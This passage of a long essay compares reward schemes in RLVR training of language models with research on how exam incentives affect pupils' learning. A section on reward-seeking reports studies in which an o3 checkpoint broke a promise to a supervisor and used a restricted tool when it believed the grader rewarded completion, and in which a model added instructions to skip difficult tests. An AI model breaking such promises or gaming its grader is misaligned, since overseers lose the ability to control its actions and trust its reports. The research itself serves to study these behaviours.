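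To see which case is more typical, Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with a version that other researchers had trained by RLVR. They drew up to 1,024 solutions per problem from each and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution's reasoning several times. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one solution had both the right answer and correct reasoning. On the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, the trained model solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing, because the base model's training data predates that competition. The advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets, and there was none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

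The researchers also ran the training themselves. From the earliest steps, a growing share of the right answers came from correct reasoning. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning. On the hard problems, right answers increased faster than correct reasoning did.

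The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain the flaws that remain in the model's reasoning. When every solution in a group has the right answer, all the advantages are zero, so nothing pushes the model from flawed solutions towards sound ones. An outcome reward can improve reasoning only while the flaws still lead to some wrong answers.

The judging model is a weak point in this evidence. DeepSeek built it by training a small model on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so it may prefer the way RLVR-trained models write. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and got the same pattern under strict and lenient voting rules, so this preference is less likely to explain the whole gap. Even so, their results show only a tendency, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) rejects any guarantee.

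### New abilities or old ones

Even if correct reasoning becomes more common, RLVR may only bring out what the base model could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@$k$, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

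$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

A problem that a model solves 1% of the time looks too hard for it after one attempt, but the model has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

RLVR-trained models did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. This held across several model families and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. The base models were also reasonably likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve.

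Wen and colleagues think the base models were guessing. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read solutions by hand. On the hardest GSM8K problems, which the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time, the base and trained models each solved 25. The base model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. Among the hardest AIME problems that each model solved and whose reasoning they could judge, the base model had correct reasoning for five of six and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but they make it hard to put the base models' success down to luck alone.

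Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@256 would fall under ordinary RLVR even if the model were learning to solve new problems. If one of eight practice solutions is right, the model's estimated chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it concentrates the model on fewer kinds of solution. In their runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, first-attempt accuracy on two hard problem sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

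They then trained only on problems for which all eight solutions were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult collections. After ordinary training, the model also solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number. This is good evidence that there were some gains despite the overall decline, but weaker evidence that the gains are new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

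Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on grade-school arithmetic. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. At each checkpoint, they planted errors in correct solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's internal states. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint. Similar classifiers could tell early checkpoints from late ones using the internal states at the final answer, but could barely do so using those at the reasoning steps.

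That supports the view that training changed which outputs the model produced more than how it represented errors. But the model had improved by only 3.3 points, so there may have been little internal change to find. Pass@256 also rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three of the 128 problems tested.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR builds new composite abilities by improving sub-tasks the model can already solve. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about 35% of the time. One could describe this as sharpening ten old skills or as acquiring a new one.

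*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal argument that no algorithm that rewards only the answer can make progress if the base model never produces a right one. Step scores could in principle help in that case, because they can distinguish a nearly correct solution from one that is far off.

Whether a model learned a skill before or during RLVR is also a separate question from whether the skill is a concept or a shortcut. A model that goes from applying a sound method in one of a hundred attempts to applying it in ninety has improved in a way that matters, even if it learned the method before RLVR began. Yue and colleagues' findings suggest a limit on what outcome rewards can add, but they are not evidence that the rewards teach shortcuts.

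### How much answers reveal about steps

An outcome reward gives one number for a solution that may have hundreds of steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the resulting loss of information can be modest when a learner works from a fixed set of recorded solutions. Their method chooses step scores whose sums match the recorded outcome rewards as closely as possible, and the learner can then use those scores as if someone had supplied them.

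Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average reward of a strategy $\pi$ for choosing steps, and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ the estimate based on the inferred scores. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

$H$ is the number of steps in a solution, $n$ the number of recorded solutions, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate scoring rules, which must include the true one. $C$ measures coverage and is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes a given step in a given situation more often than the recorded solutions do.

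If one step is scored too high and another too low, the errors can cancel in the sum. The proof shows that this can happen only to a limited extent when many solutions pass through the same situation. Different beginnings then combine with different endings, so errors that cancel in one combination show up in another.

Language models fit this condition badly. When a model writes token by token, its situation is the entire text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues note that covering single steps then means covering whole solutions, which can be exponentially harder. With $C$ unchanged, solutions ten times as long also need about a thousand times as much data for the same guarantee. For learning by trial and error, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the gap between outcome and process feedback can be exponential.

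The theorem also concerns how well a learner can maximise reward, and it defines the total reward as the sum of the true step rewards. Crossing out the sixes therefore counts as a good solution if it earns the full total. The result is relevant to whether step labels reduce the amount of data needed, but it doesn't settle whether they prevent shortcuts.

Jia and colleagues also prove a result that matters for automatic step labels like Math-Shepherd's. Using the chance of success itself as the step reward can lead to a worse strategy. Rewarding each step for how much it changes that chance preserves the best strategy. A developer can therefore get useful step rewards from outcome checks, but has to choose the right quantity to reward.

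Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, show the conditions under which training on outcomes must produce information about steps. Their model judges solutions instead of writing them. It reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons about them in writing, labels each step, and predicts whether the final answer is right, but training rewards only this last prediction.

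Let $Z$ be the model's written reasoning, $Y$ the true labels of the steps and $D$ the true outcome. Let $E$ be the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts reasoning, and $P_e$ its error rate on outcomes. The theorems combine to give

$$I(Z;Y\mid E)\;\ge\; H(D\mid E)\;-\;H_b(P_e)\;-\;H(D\mid Y,E).$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning carries about the steps beyond what $E$ already contains. The term $H(D\mid E)$ on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model reasons. The other terms subtract the uncertainty due to the model's errors and the uncertainty that would remain if it knew every step label. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely beforehand (1 bit), the model errs 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and 0.1 bits of uncertainty would remain given the step labels. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits about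 which steps are correct.

The bound becomes useless when the right side falls to zero or below, which can happen in several ways:

- The model can guess the outcome from superficial features of the solution, so little uncertainty remains for reasoning to resolve.
- Training fails to reduce its errors.
- The steps only loosely determine the outcome. An AI agent may fail, for example, because it left out an action, even though every step it took was valid.

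Fan and colleagues add that a weak model may fail to express useful information as faithful step-by-step reasoning. If a judge practised only on correct solutions to the four lucky fractions, every outcome would be right, so the judge would have nothing to find out and the bound would guarantee nothing.

In the main experiment, training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score for locating mistakes in mathematical solutions from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. The written reasoning seems essential, since a related model gained 13.9 points when it reasoned first and only 0.7 when it gave labels straight away. Gains were smaller on agent tasks. A weaker 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on outcomes rose quickly, but its ability to find mistakes peaked early and then declined, which the researchers attribute to a shortcut.

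These results strengthen the earlier finding by Uesato and colleagues that reward models trained on answers can come to match human judgments of individual steps. The results apply less directly to models that solve problems. A model that judges solutions benefits from looking for faulty steps because they are evidence about the outcome. But a model that solves problems is rewarded for any route to the right answer, and the theorem doesn't require its reasoning to be sound.

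### Methods the teacher doesn't know

Another argument for outcome rewards is that step labels may confine a model to methods its teachers know. DeepSeek-AI skipped imitation in its first model because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit exploration. It adds that people's written solutions often omit the checking and reconsidering that helped the model. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents, also argues that learning from outcomes lets a model discover strategies that may not exist in human-prepared data, but warns that on the open web such training may reward spurious correlations.

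The argument is more persuasive against imitation than against process rewards. A labeller who checks only whether a step is true can approve one that no person would have thought of. But labellers may misjudge unfamiliar steps, and a PRM trained mostly on conventional solutions may penalize a solution for being unusual. The risk should grow as models become more capable than the people who label their work.

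The value of training without a teacher depends on whether outcome training finds new methods, and Yue and colleagues' results cast doubt on that. DeepSeek's evidence that it does is also open to question, because the web pages in its base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out the influence of such answers, the company ran its recipe on a 7-billion-parameter model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-trained version. This suggests that RLVR can improve reasoning without examples from an earlier reasoning model, though it doesn't show that the methods were new.

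Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, can also extend what a model can do. Yue and colleagues found that it widened the range of problems a model could solve, while RLVR did not. In DeepSeek's own comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after large-scale reinforcement learning, and one of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 72.6%. The company still expects that going beyond human intelligence may take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, since there would be no better teacher to imitate.

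## The case that students are the wrong guide to models

DeepSeek chose outcome rewards without considering how pupils respond to exams, and that may be the right way to decide. One reason is that pressure for results may harm pupils by changing why they study, while training may change nothing comparable in a model. Another is that the problem with a bad reward may have nothing to do with psychology. If a measure rewards the wrong thing, anyone or anything that pursues it will end up doing the wrong thing, and developers could see that by examining the reward, without studying children.

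These two objections don't fit together very well. One is that pupils and models differ too much for the comparison to work, and the other is that the differences hardly matter. A reader can accept either without the other.

### What a pupil has and a model may lack

| | Pupil | Model in RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | May already enjoy the subject, and can lose that enjoyment | The reward formulas contain no term for interest |
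| Effort | Finds work tiring, so an easier method appeals even if it earns no more | A long solution earns as much as a short one unless the developer penalises length |
| Pressure | May become anxious about a test | Training works without any equivalent of anxiety |
| Choice | Decides how to study and for how long | The developer picks the problems and an algorithm changes the weights |
| Delay | Often works now for a reward weeks later | The verifier scores a solution before the next update |
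| Practice | Learns from a few examples and some homework | Writes a vast number of solutions |
| Mistakes | Makes mistakes that teachers can mostly anticipate | May make mistakes that no pupil would |

Economists usually put effort at the centre of the pupil's side. Hirshleifer (2021), in *Incentives for Effort or Outputs*, a field trial in Indian schools, describes a pupil who chooses an amount of effort $e$ to maximise

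$$U = p_m\,M(e) + p_y\,Y(e) - c(e).$$

$M$ is the pupil's mastery of the practice material, $Y$ is performance on the test, $p_m$ and $p_y$ are the payments for each, and $c$ is the cost of effort. The pupil keeps working until a little more effort would cost more than it earns. Hirshleifer adds that pupils may give too much weight to the present and often don't know which study methods work. Even college students who have tried a better method may not notice that it is better. A reward for test results can therefore fail because it comes too late or because the pupil doesn't know how to earn it.

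GRPO has no $c(e)$, and its update doesn't depend on the model knowing which method works. Doubling $p_y$ gives a pupil a reason to work harder, but doubling every reward in a GRPO group leaves the advantages unchanged because the standard deviation doubles too. The four solutions to 16/64, for example, would have the same advantages if they earned 2, 2, 2 and 0 instead of 1, 1, 1 and 0.

The worry that prizes drive out interest also applies only to learners who are already interested. Earlier training might have given a model something that works like interest, and researchers have tested whether describing a reward differently changes what a model learns. But nothing in the training procedure gives a reason to expect the same effect in models as in classrooms.

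### Whether a model comes to want its reward

The word "reward" is part of the difficulty. In slides on what a reward function corresponds to in people, de Font Reaulx distinguishes two requirements, that it supply signals that update the learner and that it be something the learner tries to achieve. Pupils work to get a school prize, so it clearly meets the second requirement. The reward in RLVR clearly meets the first, because the update reinforces a rewarded solution whether or not anything in the model represents the verifier.

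Since 2022, some AI safety researchers have argued from this that trained systems don't generally aim at reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press reinforces whatever computations led to the rubbish going in, so the robot should end up inclined to put rubbish in bins. It has no obvious reason to seize the button. Training does select for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward, such as rubbish in bins. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who spread their genes, yet most people care about food, friends and children rather than the number of copies of their genes.

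If that is right, a reward for answers can't affect a model the way a prize affects a pupil, because the model never comes to care about the reward.

In the forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern gives a counterexample. A simple network that takes no input must choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A basic reinforcement learning algorithm trains the network until it always picks left. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps picking left until it has had a lot more training. Now suppose the same algorithm trains a network with memory, which sees the history of its own rewards and has practised on many such switches. After a few failures, perhaps five, this network changes levers with no further training. An algorithm that contains no plan for pursuing reward has therefore produced a network that follows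 the reward when it moves.

The 2022 argument rests on the assumption that a system has no thoughts about reward early in training, so updates cannot reinforce them. That is reasonable for a robot trained from scratch, but a language model has read about rewards, graders and exams before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have such thoughts.

The best evidence that this happens comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), which defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader's preferences by training each copy on invented documents. They used training rather than prompting because a model might disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test. They applied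 the method to checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3, before any safety training.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't complete its task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

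| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

At the late checkpoint, the 87% rate of breaking the promise was close to the rate before the researchers instilled any beliefs. So the model already tended to break the promise, and believing that honesty would be rewarded stopped it. The early checkpoint is harder to interpret, because both sets of documents cut its rate well below the starting rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general.

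A pupil who studies the examiner as well as the subject behaves in much the same way. Models sometimes sound like such pupils too. OpenAI has published an excerpt from a safety test in which a model's reasoning mentions wanting to "pass" and caring only about the "grade for this conversation". This wording is weaker evidence than the experiment because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, what a model writes about its grader often doesn't match what it then does, and a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it.

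Not all gaming requires such beliefs. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a model that always adds an instruction to skip difficult tests. The model could have learned this as a narrow habit because it was rewarded, without reasoning about reward. The article also reports that Anthropic's monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal states found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Unless the monitor misses many cases, most of that model's learning took place without such awareness.

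People who work closely with these models still disagree about how to describe them. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 forum discussion, one side argues that a model pursuing a goal, such as satisfying the user, would change its behaviour if it learned that the behaviour didn't serve that goal. They say Anthropic's Opus hardly changes, which looks more like "obeying an overpowering urge". The other side cites the experiment with opposite beliefs. Both descriptions could be accurate, for different models or even for different tasks given to the same model.

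So the claim that training can't give a model anything like a pupil's interest in the grade is too strong. But classroom researchers worry about more than that interest. The experiment doesn't show that the reward displaced an earlier interest in the work or caused the model to learn less about programming.

### Far more practice, and different mistakes

DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote at least 166,400 solutions during training, and no pupil practises on that scale. The difference might affect what a learner picks up as well as how quickly.

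Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, compared two kinds of network on the same simple tasks. One learned each task slowly, through many small changes to its weights. The other had already practised on a large number of similar tasks, so that it could learn a new one from a few examples by using its memory. In one task, the networks had to learn the relation

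$$y = Wx + \varepsilon$$

between inputs $x$ and outputs $y$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. Mathematicians can break the matrix $W$ into separate patterns of different strengths. The slow network learned the patterns in order of strength, with a pattern four times as strong taking roughly a quarter of the time. The fast network learned almost all of them at once. Rabinowitz found the same contrast when the networks fitted curves and when they chose among options whose payoffs depended on the context.

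People also learn from few examples, so Rabinowitz suggested that they and slow-learning networks may progress through the same material very differently. If so, a half-trained network may have learned the most prominent pattern and little else, while a pupil halfway through a course might have a rough idea of everything. This was a hypothesis, since the study had no human subjects and used networks that were tiny by present standards. The contrast is also less clear for language models, because RLVR changes their weights slowly but they can pick up a new rule from a few examples in a prompt.

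A different objection is about how to find out what a model has learned. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam can show that a person understands something because people misunderstand in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake.

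To make this precise, let $f$ be a learner's interpretation of a concept, a function that marks every relevant example as valid or invalid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of all interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a *keystone* if it is a smallest set for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = f^* .$$

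A person who answers all the questions in $S$ correctly must therefore have the right interpretation. But this holds only for interpretations in $\mathcal{F}_h$. If a model can misunderstand in ways that people don't, it can answer the same questions correctly without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model that had defined a concept correctly failed to use it. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. The failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. The researchers doubled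 the recognition rate so that guessing would score 1, so 0.55 corresponds to about 27.5% wrong answers.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date. The study also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, which teachers might dispute. Bob, who learned Hannibal's campaigns by rote, would probably be good at definitions. Still, the logical point doesn't depend on the rates. The fraction 12/24 is a good test of whether a pupil has been crossing out digits, because people know that pupils do this. A model might pass that test and then fail after some change that no teacher would think to make. This is a strong reason not to trust classroom exams as tests of models, but a much weaker reason to ignore what we can learn about rewards from classrooms.

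### Easily learned rules in place of saved effort

Models can learn shortcuts despite these differences. Højmark and colleagues describe two well-known cases. One research team rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Another network, meant to detect pneumonia, learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Neither system had a student's reasons for taking shortcuts, such as lost interest, worry about an exam or a wish to avoid work.

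A student who can get the same mark with either of two methods has a reason to pick the less tiring one. A preference for easily learned rules may have a similar effect in training. When two rules earn the same reward, training tends to settle on the one that takes less learning, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume in their theorem about shortcuts. It is therefore reasonable to expect some of the same failures in models, even if saving effort doesn't explain them.

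Students can stand in for models only to a limited extent, because a method that is laborious for a student may already be easy for a model. Rabinowitz's comparison gives another reason for caution, since it shows that what a network learns first depends partly on what it has learned before.

The remedies may not work for models either. A teacher can reduce shallow learning by making the subject more interesting, because a pupil who finds fractions interesting may do the harder work for no extra marks. A developer has to change which rule earns reward, for example by including 12/24 in the practice problems, or change which rule is easier to learn.

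### A bad measure misleads anyone

The other objection comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while critics thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills that the tests measured. A footnote describes a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

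In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. If the employer can't measure some of the important tasks, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. Most of the analysis assumes a worker who dislikes risk, but they note that the problem can arise without that assumption, whenever the employer can't observe the true value of the work well enough to pay for it directly.

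Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, uses a model of this kind to describe any performance measure by two properties. Distortion is how far the measure departs from what the employer values, and risk is how much it depends on chance. The calculation for distortion is short. Let $a$ be a list of the worker's efforts on different tasks. Let $f$ list what a unit of each effort is worth, and $g$ what the measure pays for it, so that

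$$\text{value} = f \cdot a, \qquad \text{reward} = g \cdot a .$$

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, works out the consequences when effort costs the worker $\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\cdot a$. If the employer multiplies the reward by a strength $s$, the worker maximises

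$$s\,(g\cdot a) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\cdot a ,$$

and the best choice is $a = s\,g$. The worker's effort follows the reward $g$ exactly, whatever the employer values. All the employer can do is adjust $s$. With the best $s$, and ignoring risk, the value of the work minus its cost is a fraction of what it would be if the employer could dictate the effort directly:

$$\frac{(f\cdot g)^2}{(f\cdot f)(g\cdot g)} = \cos^2\theta .$$

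Here $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$, and its cosine is Baker's measure of how closely they align. A cosine of 1 means the reward encourages exactly what the employer values, in the right proportions, and a cosine of 0 means it is useless.

Suppose a learner can put effort into calculation, understanding and looking convincing. A developer values the first two equally and does not value the third, so $f = (1,1,0)$.

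| Reward | $g$ | Cosine | Share of the best possible net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 50% |
| Steps, with a perfect grader | (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 100% |
| Steps, with a grader that pays somewhat for looks | (1, 1, 1) | 0.82 | 67% |
| Steps, with a grader that pays heavily for looks | (1, 1, 2) | 0.58 | 33% |

For the last row, $f\cdot g = 2$, and the lengths of $f$ and $g$ are $\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{6}$, so the cosine is $2/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.58$. The step reward does better than the answer reward when its weight on looks is below $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Above that, so much effort goes into looking convincing that the developer would do better to ignore the steps.

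A flawed step reward can still be useful when mixed with the answer reward. Adding a quarter of the worst step reward to the answer reward gives $g = (1.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.5)$, which has a cosine of 0.77, higher than either reward alone.

The ranking also depends on how much the developer values understanding relative to calculation. The learner puts no effort into understanding under the answer reward, but puts in a little under even the worst step reward. If understanding were worth three times as much as calculation, the cosines would be 0.32 for the answer reward and 0.52 for the worst step reward, and the developer should choose the step reward instead.

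This argument applies equally to a teacher and a factory worker, and perhaps to a training algorithm. It involves no pupils and makes no mention of interest, anxiety or laziness. It also doesn't favour either side of the dispute about rewards. The critics of test-based pay used this kind of reasoning against paying for results, while Hirshleifer cites Baker as a warning against paying for inputs such as practice.

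### What the arithmetic leaves out

The numbers in $g$ are assumptions, and the real values have to be measured. If the practice problems are the four lucky fractions, an answer reward has no weight on understanding. If they are drawn from all 720 fractions, a learner needs some understanding to get the answers right, so $g$ might be closer to $(1,\ 0.5,\ 0)$, which has a cosine of 0.95. People who favour outcome rewards could therefore accept the whole theory and still disagree with the example.

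The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent and equally costly. Budde shows how much this matters with a worker who has two tasks, only one of them valuable, and a measure that pays equally for both. The share of the best possible value is 1/2 if the tasks are independent. It rises to 3/4 if effort on each makes the other easier by a certain amount, because the worker should then be doing some of both anyway. The same calculation applies to calculation and understanding:

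| How calculation and understanding interact | Answers only | Steps, paying heavily for looks |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 50% | 33% |
| Each makes the other easier | 75% | 50% |
| Each makes the other harder | 25% | 25% |

Whether practice at getting answers helps or hinders understanding therefore matters more here than the choice of reward. This depends on the learner and can't be derived from the theory, but it can be measured with classroom experiments for pupils and training experiments for models. The need for such evidence about the learner is the best reply to the claim that nobody needs psychology, though it doesn't show that the results for pupils will hold for models.

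The theory also assumes that teachers will do some teaching without a bonus. A fixed wage can be the best way to pay them only because of this. RLVR has no useful equivalent of a fixed wage, since a model learns nothing when every solution earns the same reward. The theory's worker also knows what the measure pays for and responds to it at once, while a model has to happen to produce a rewarded behaviour before training can reinforce it. A flaw in the grader may therefore go unexploited for a long time.

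The theory also doesn't describe what happens on new tasks. It counts the value of the effort that the reward induces, but a shortcut causes harm later, when the incidental features it relies on change. A developer could try to account for this in $f$ by giving understanding a high value, but would need to know in advance how much understanding helps with problems that nobody has written yet.

Finally, the theory holds $g$ fixed, but training can change what a real grader rewards. A step reward might start at $(1,\ 1,\ 0.5)$, with a cosine of 0.94, and drift towards $(1,\ 1,\ 2)$ as the model's solutions shift towards the kinds that the grader most easily gives high scores. A developer who tested the grader only on solutions from before training would prefer it to the answer reward, even though the answer reward would be the better choice by the end of training.

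## Do rewards for results make students learn superficially?

The classroom argument starts from the claim that pressure for results makes pupils learn superficially. Pressure might change how pupils study by making them anxious or by drawing their attention from the subject to the mark. But the test might also reward something other than understanding, in which case even calm, sensible pupils and teachers would neglect understanding. Psychologists have mostly studied the effect of pressure, in short experiments. Researchers on testing have studied what happens to scores when a school system attaches consequences to them.

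### A graded test for fifth-graders

*Autonomy in children's learning* (Grolnick and Ryan, 1987) provides the most direct support for the claim. In its experiment, 91 fifth-graders read under one of three sets of instructions. In the controlling condition, the children expected a graded test. In the noncontrolling condition, they expected questions but knew their answers would not be graded. In the nondirected condition, nobody asked them to learn anything. The researchers measured how many facts the children could recall (rote learning) and how well they had grasped the ideas (conceptual learning). They also asked the children about interest and pressure, and tested rote learning again about eight days later.

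| Condition | Rote learning | Conceptual learning | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Noncontrolling | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Nondirected | Lower | Higher | Higher |

Children in the controlling condition felt more pressure. They also forgot more over the eight days, so some of the benefit of the graded test was short-lived even for rote learning.

The children in the noncontrolling condition also knew they would have to answer questions, yet they remembered more than the children with no task and understood as much. So expecting a check on what they had learned did not make their learning superficial. The damage came from the grade and the pressuring way the experimenter presented the task, which is a narrower finding than the claim that results themselves are the problem.

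To compare experiments like this one, researchers use an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sigma}.$$

*Performance Effects of Motivational State* (Utman, 1997), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), reports that the noncontrolling group did 0.49σ better than the controlling group on conceptual learning. A typical child in the noncontrolling group would therefore have done better than about 69% of the controlling group. On rote learning, the controlling group did slightly better, by 0.29σ.

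These figures are imprecise. If each group had about 30 children, the standard error of the conceptual result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{30}+\frac{1}{30}+\frac{0.49^2}{2\times 60}} \approx 0.26,$$

so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 1σ.

*Quality of Learning With an Active Versus Passive Motivational Set* (Benware and Deci, 1984) found a much larger difference. Participants read an article about the brain. Some expected to teach it to another student, while others expected a test on it. Those who expected to teach learned more of the concepts, by 1.77σ in Utman's table. The two groups did not differ reliably on rote learning, and they reported spending equal time on the article, so extra study doesn't explain the result.

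However, preparing to teach differs from preparing for a test. Explaining an article requires working out how its ideas fit together, which might improve understanding whether or not the person feels free. Teaching can also be stressful. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the purpose of studying affects learning than that pressure harms it.

Few other experiments at the time tested the same thing. Flink, Boggiano and Barrett (1990) reviewed how controlling methods affect performance. They listed four studies that found these methods harmed conceptual learning and noted a possible exception.

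### Controlling and informative rewards

The usual explanation for these results is cognitive evaluation theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. According to the theory, a reward can be controlling, meaning that the person feels pressured to behave in a certain way, or informative, meaning that it shows them how well they are doing. Most rewards are a bit of both, and their effect depends on which aspect is more noticeable.

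If pupils feel that a reward is controlling, they start to see it as the reason for doing the work, and their own interest declines. Their interest survives or grows if they see the reward mainly as a sign that they are becoming competent. In *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, Deci and Ryan (1987) extend this distinction from rewards to whole settings, such as classrooms, and to the ways people motivate themselves.

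To explain superficial learning, the theory also has to assume that pupils who work for a reward have no reason to do more than it requires. They would then memorise what they expect on the test and ignore how it fits together, while interested pupils would think about the material beyond what anyone will ask. This is plausible, but most research on the theory measured interest rather than learning.

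The theory also becomes circular if researchers call a reward controlling only after seeing that it did harm, because no result could then count against it. Grolnick and Ryan avoided this by asking the children how much pressure they felt.

Rewards for results and rewards for steps can each be controlling or informative. For example, a teacher can give a pupil useful information about an answer, or dictate every line of the working. On this theory, closely supervising the steps could do more harm than a test at the end.

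### Harvest mice and the teacher's red pen

In *Effects of Autonomy Supportive vs. Controlling Teachers' Behavior on Students' Achievements*, Hofferber, Eckes and Wilde (2014) tested the theory in ordinary biology lessons. Eighty-five seventh-graders in four classes at two German schools spent three hours studying how harvest mice climb. The same teacher taught every class, using memorised phrases, and behaved in a controlling way in one class at each school.

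In the controlling classes, the teacher chose the groups and the order of the tasks, told pupils when they had to finish, gave marks and corrected worksheets in red. Pupils in the other classes could choose their groups and the order of their tasks, got no marks, and had their worksheets corrected in green. The teacher praised pupils in the controlling classes for working "just as I wanted you to do it", and told pupils in the other classes that they had observed the mouse's climbing well.

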